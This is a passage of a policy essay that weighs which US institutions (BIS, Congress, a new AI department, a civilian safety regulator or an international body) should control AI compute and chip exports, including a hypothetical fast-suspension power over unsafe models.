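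Bessent was also deeply involved in talks with China, so the government might later relax the rule for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a deal on minerals.

Congress can question Kessler about the rule, but National Security Council staff don't need Senate confirmation and rarely testify. The official who has to defend the rule may therefore not have chosen its terms.

### Whether security agencies should control compute

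Security agencies already have the legal authority to stop chips at the border. BIS can inspect shipments and seize goods, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal cases. Intelligence agencies can identify a shell company that looks like an ordinary buyer. A new regulator would need years to develop these abilities and might never get the same access to secret information.

An agreement with China would also need American intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centers, whichever office was in charge.

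The main objection is that these agencies are responsible for protecting the United States from rivals, not from careless American labs. The order against Mythos and Fable is a partial exception, because officials acted against an American developer but had to do it by restricting foreigners.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, as Anthropic found when it received an order without details. The Commerce Department also has to consider American business, and under Trump it has changed chip policy in exchange for minerals and a share of H200 revenue. A safety measure could be traded away in the same way. For example, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could require a Chinese buyer to test its models, then drop the requirement in exchange for a large purchase of American goods.

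This is more an argument against letting BIS decide what is dangerous than against using BIS. Customs officers can enforce a limit that someone else chose. Similarly, a different agency could set the safety standard while BIS kept tracking chips and catching smugglers.

### Who else could control compute

The main alternatives would take different parts of BIS's work:

| New owner | What it would take over from BIS | What else it would need |
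|---|---|---|
| Congress, by reviewing sales | The final decision on some chip sales to China | Technical advice and enough votes to overcome a veto |
| A dedicated AI department | Licensing of AI chips and rules for data centers | Enforcement staff and power over training in the United States |
| A civilian safety regulator | Judgments about which models and safeguards are acceptable | Legal power over American labs, which BIS lacks |
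| An international body | The terms on which member countries export chips | Inspectors, chip records and the members' consent |

**Congressional review.** The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat sales of advanced chips to China much like major arms sales. Commerce would have to notify Congress, which would then have 30 days to block a license. The 2018 act already requires 30 days' notice for some exports to countries that support terrorism. The notice must explain why the sale serves the national interest and how it would affect the buyer's military. A similar requirement for the H200 would have made officials justify each sale.

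Congress would find it harder to stop a sale, because the President can veto a resolution of disapproval, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Lawmakers who see China as the main danger would also have little reason to ask about accidents. Congressional review would therefore make decisions more open, but it would not give safety more weight in them.

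A single AI department could combine CAISI's testing with BIS's control over chips, so the powers to examine a model and to restrict it would no longer sit in separate offices. But creating it would split BIS's work awkwardly, because the inspectors and investigators who handle chips also handle chipmaking machines, aircraft parts and other exports.

The department might also have to promote American AI, which could conflict with restraining it. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly because critics thought the two jobs were incompatible, and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

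**A civilian safety regulator** would do the most to address accidents in American labs. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would fit such a regulator. Anthropic said after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

In June, a regulator with that power could have tested Amazon's findings against a published standard and, if necessary, restricted Fable 5 for Americans as well as foreigners. It would need to act quickly, so Congress could, for example, let it suspend a model immediately for two weeks but require it to publish its reasons and allow an appeal if it wanted a longer suspension.

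The regulator could join the departments that review export applications for large numbers of chips without taking over licensing. If a Chinese cloud company applied for 1,000 H200s, BIS would still check for military links and smuggling, while the regulator asked what the company's customers would train and how they would test it. The regulator could become too close to the companies it supervised, so it would need protected funding and enough technical staff of its own.

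Ramiah and colleagues propose that an international body set the terms of chip exports. BIS would then keep its inspectors but lose much of its discretion. It couldn't refuse chips to a Chinese lab that met the agreed standard just to preserve an American lead, and the United States couldn't exempt an American lab that failed to meet it.

The present US government opposes global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to accept an international body that controls compute. A more receptive government would still face obstacles. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning that arms-control verification took decades to build and that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." It adds that Anthropic's analysis never mentioned China, whose participation would be essential. An international body would also need chip records that BIS now collects partly to keep chips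 away from China.
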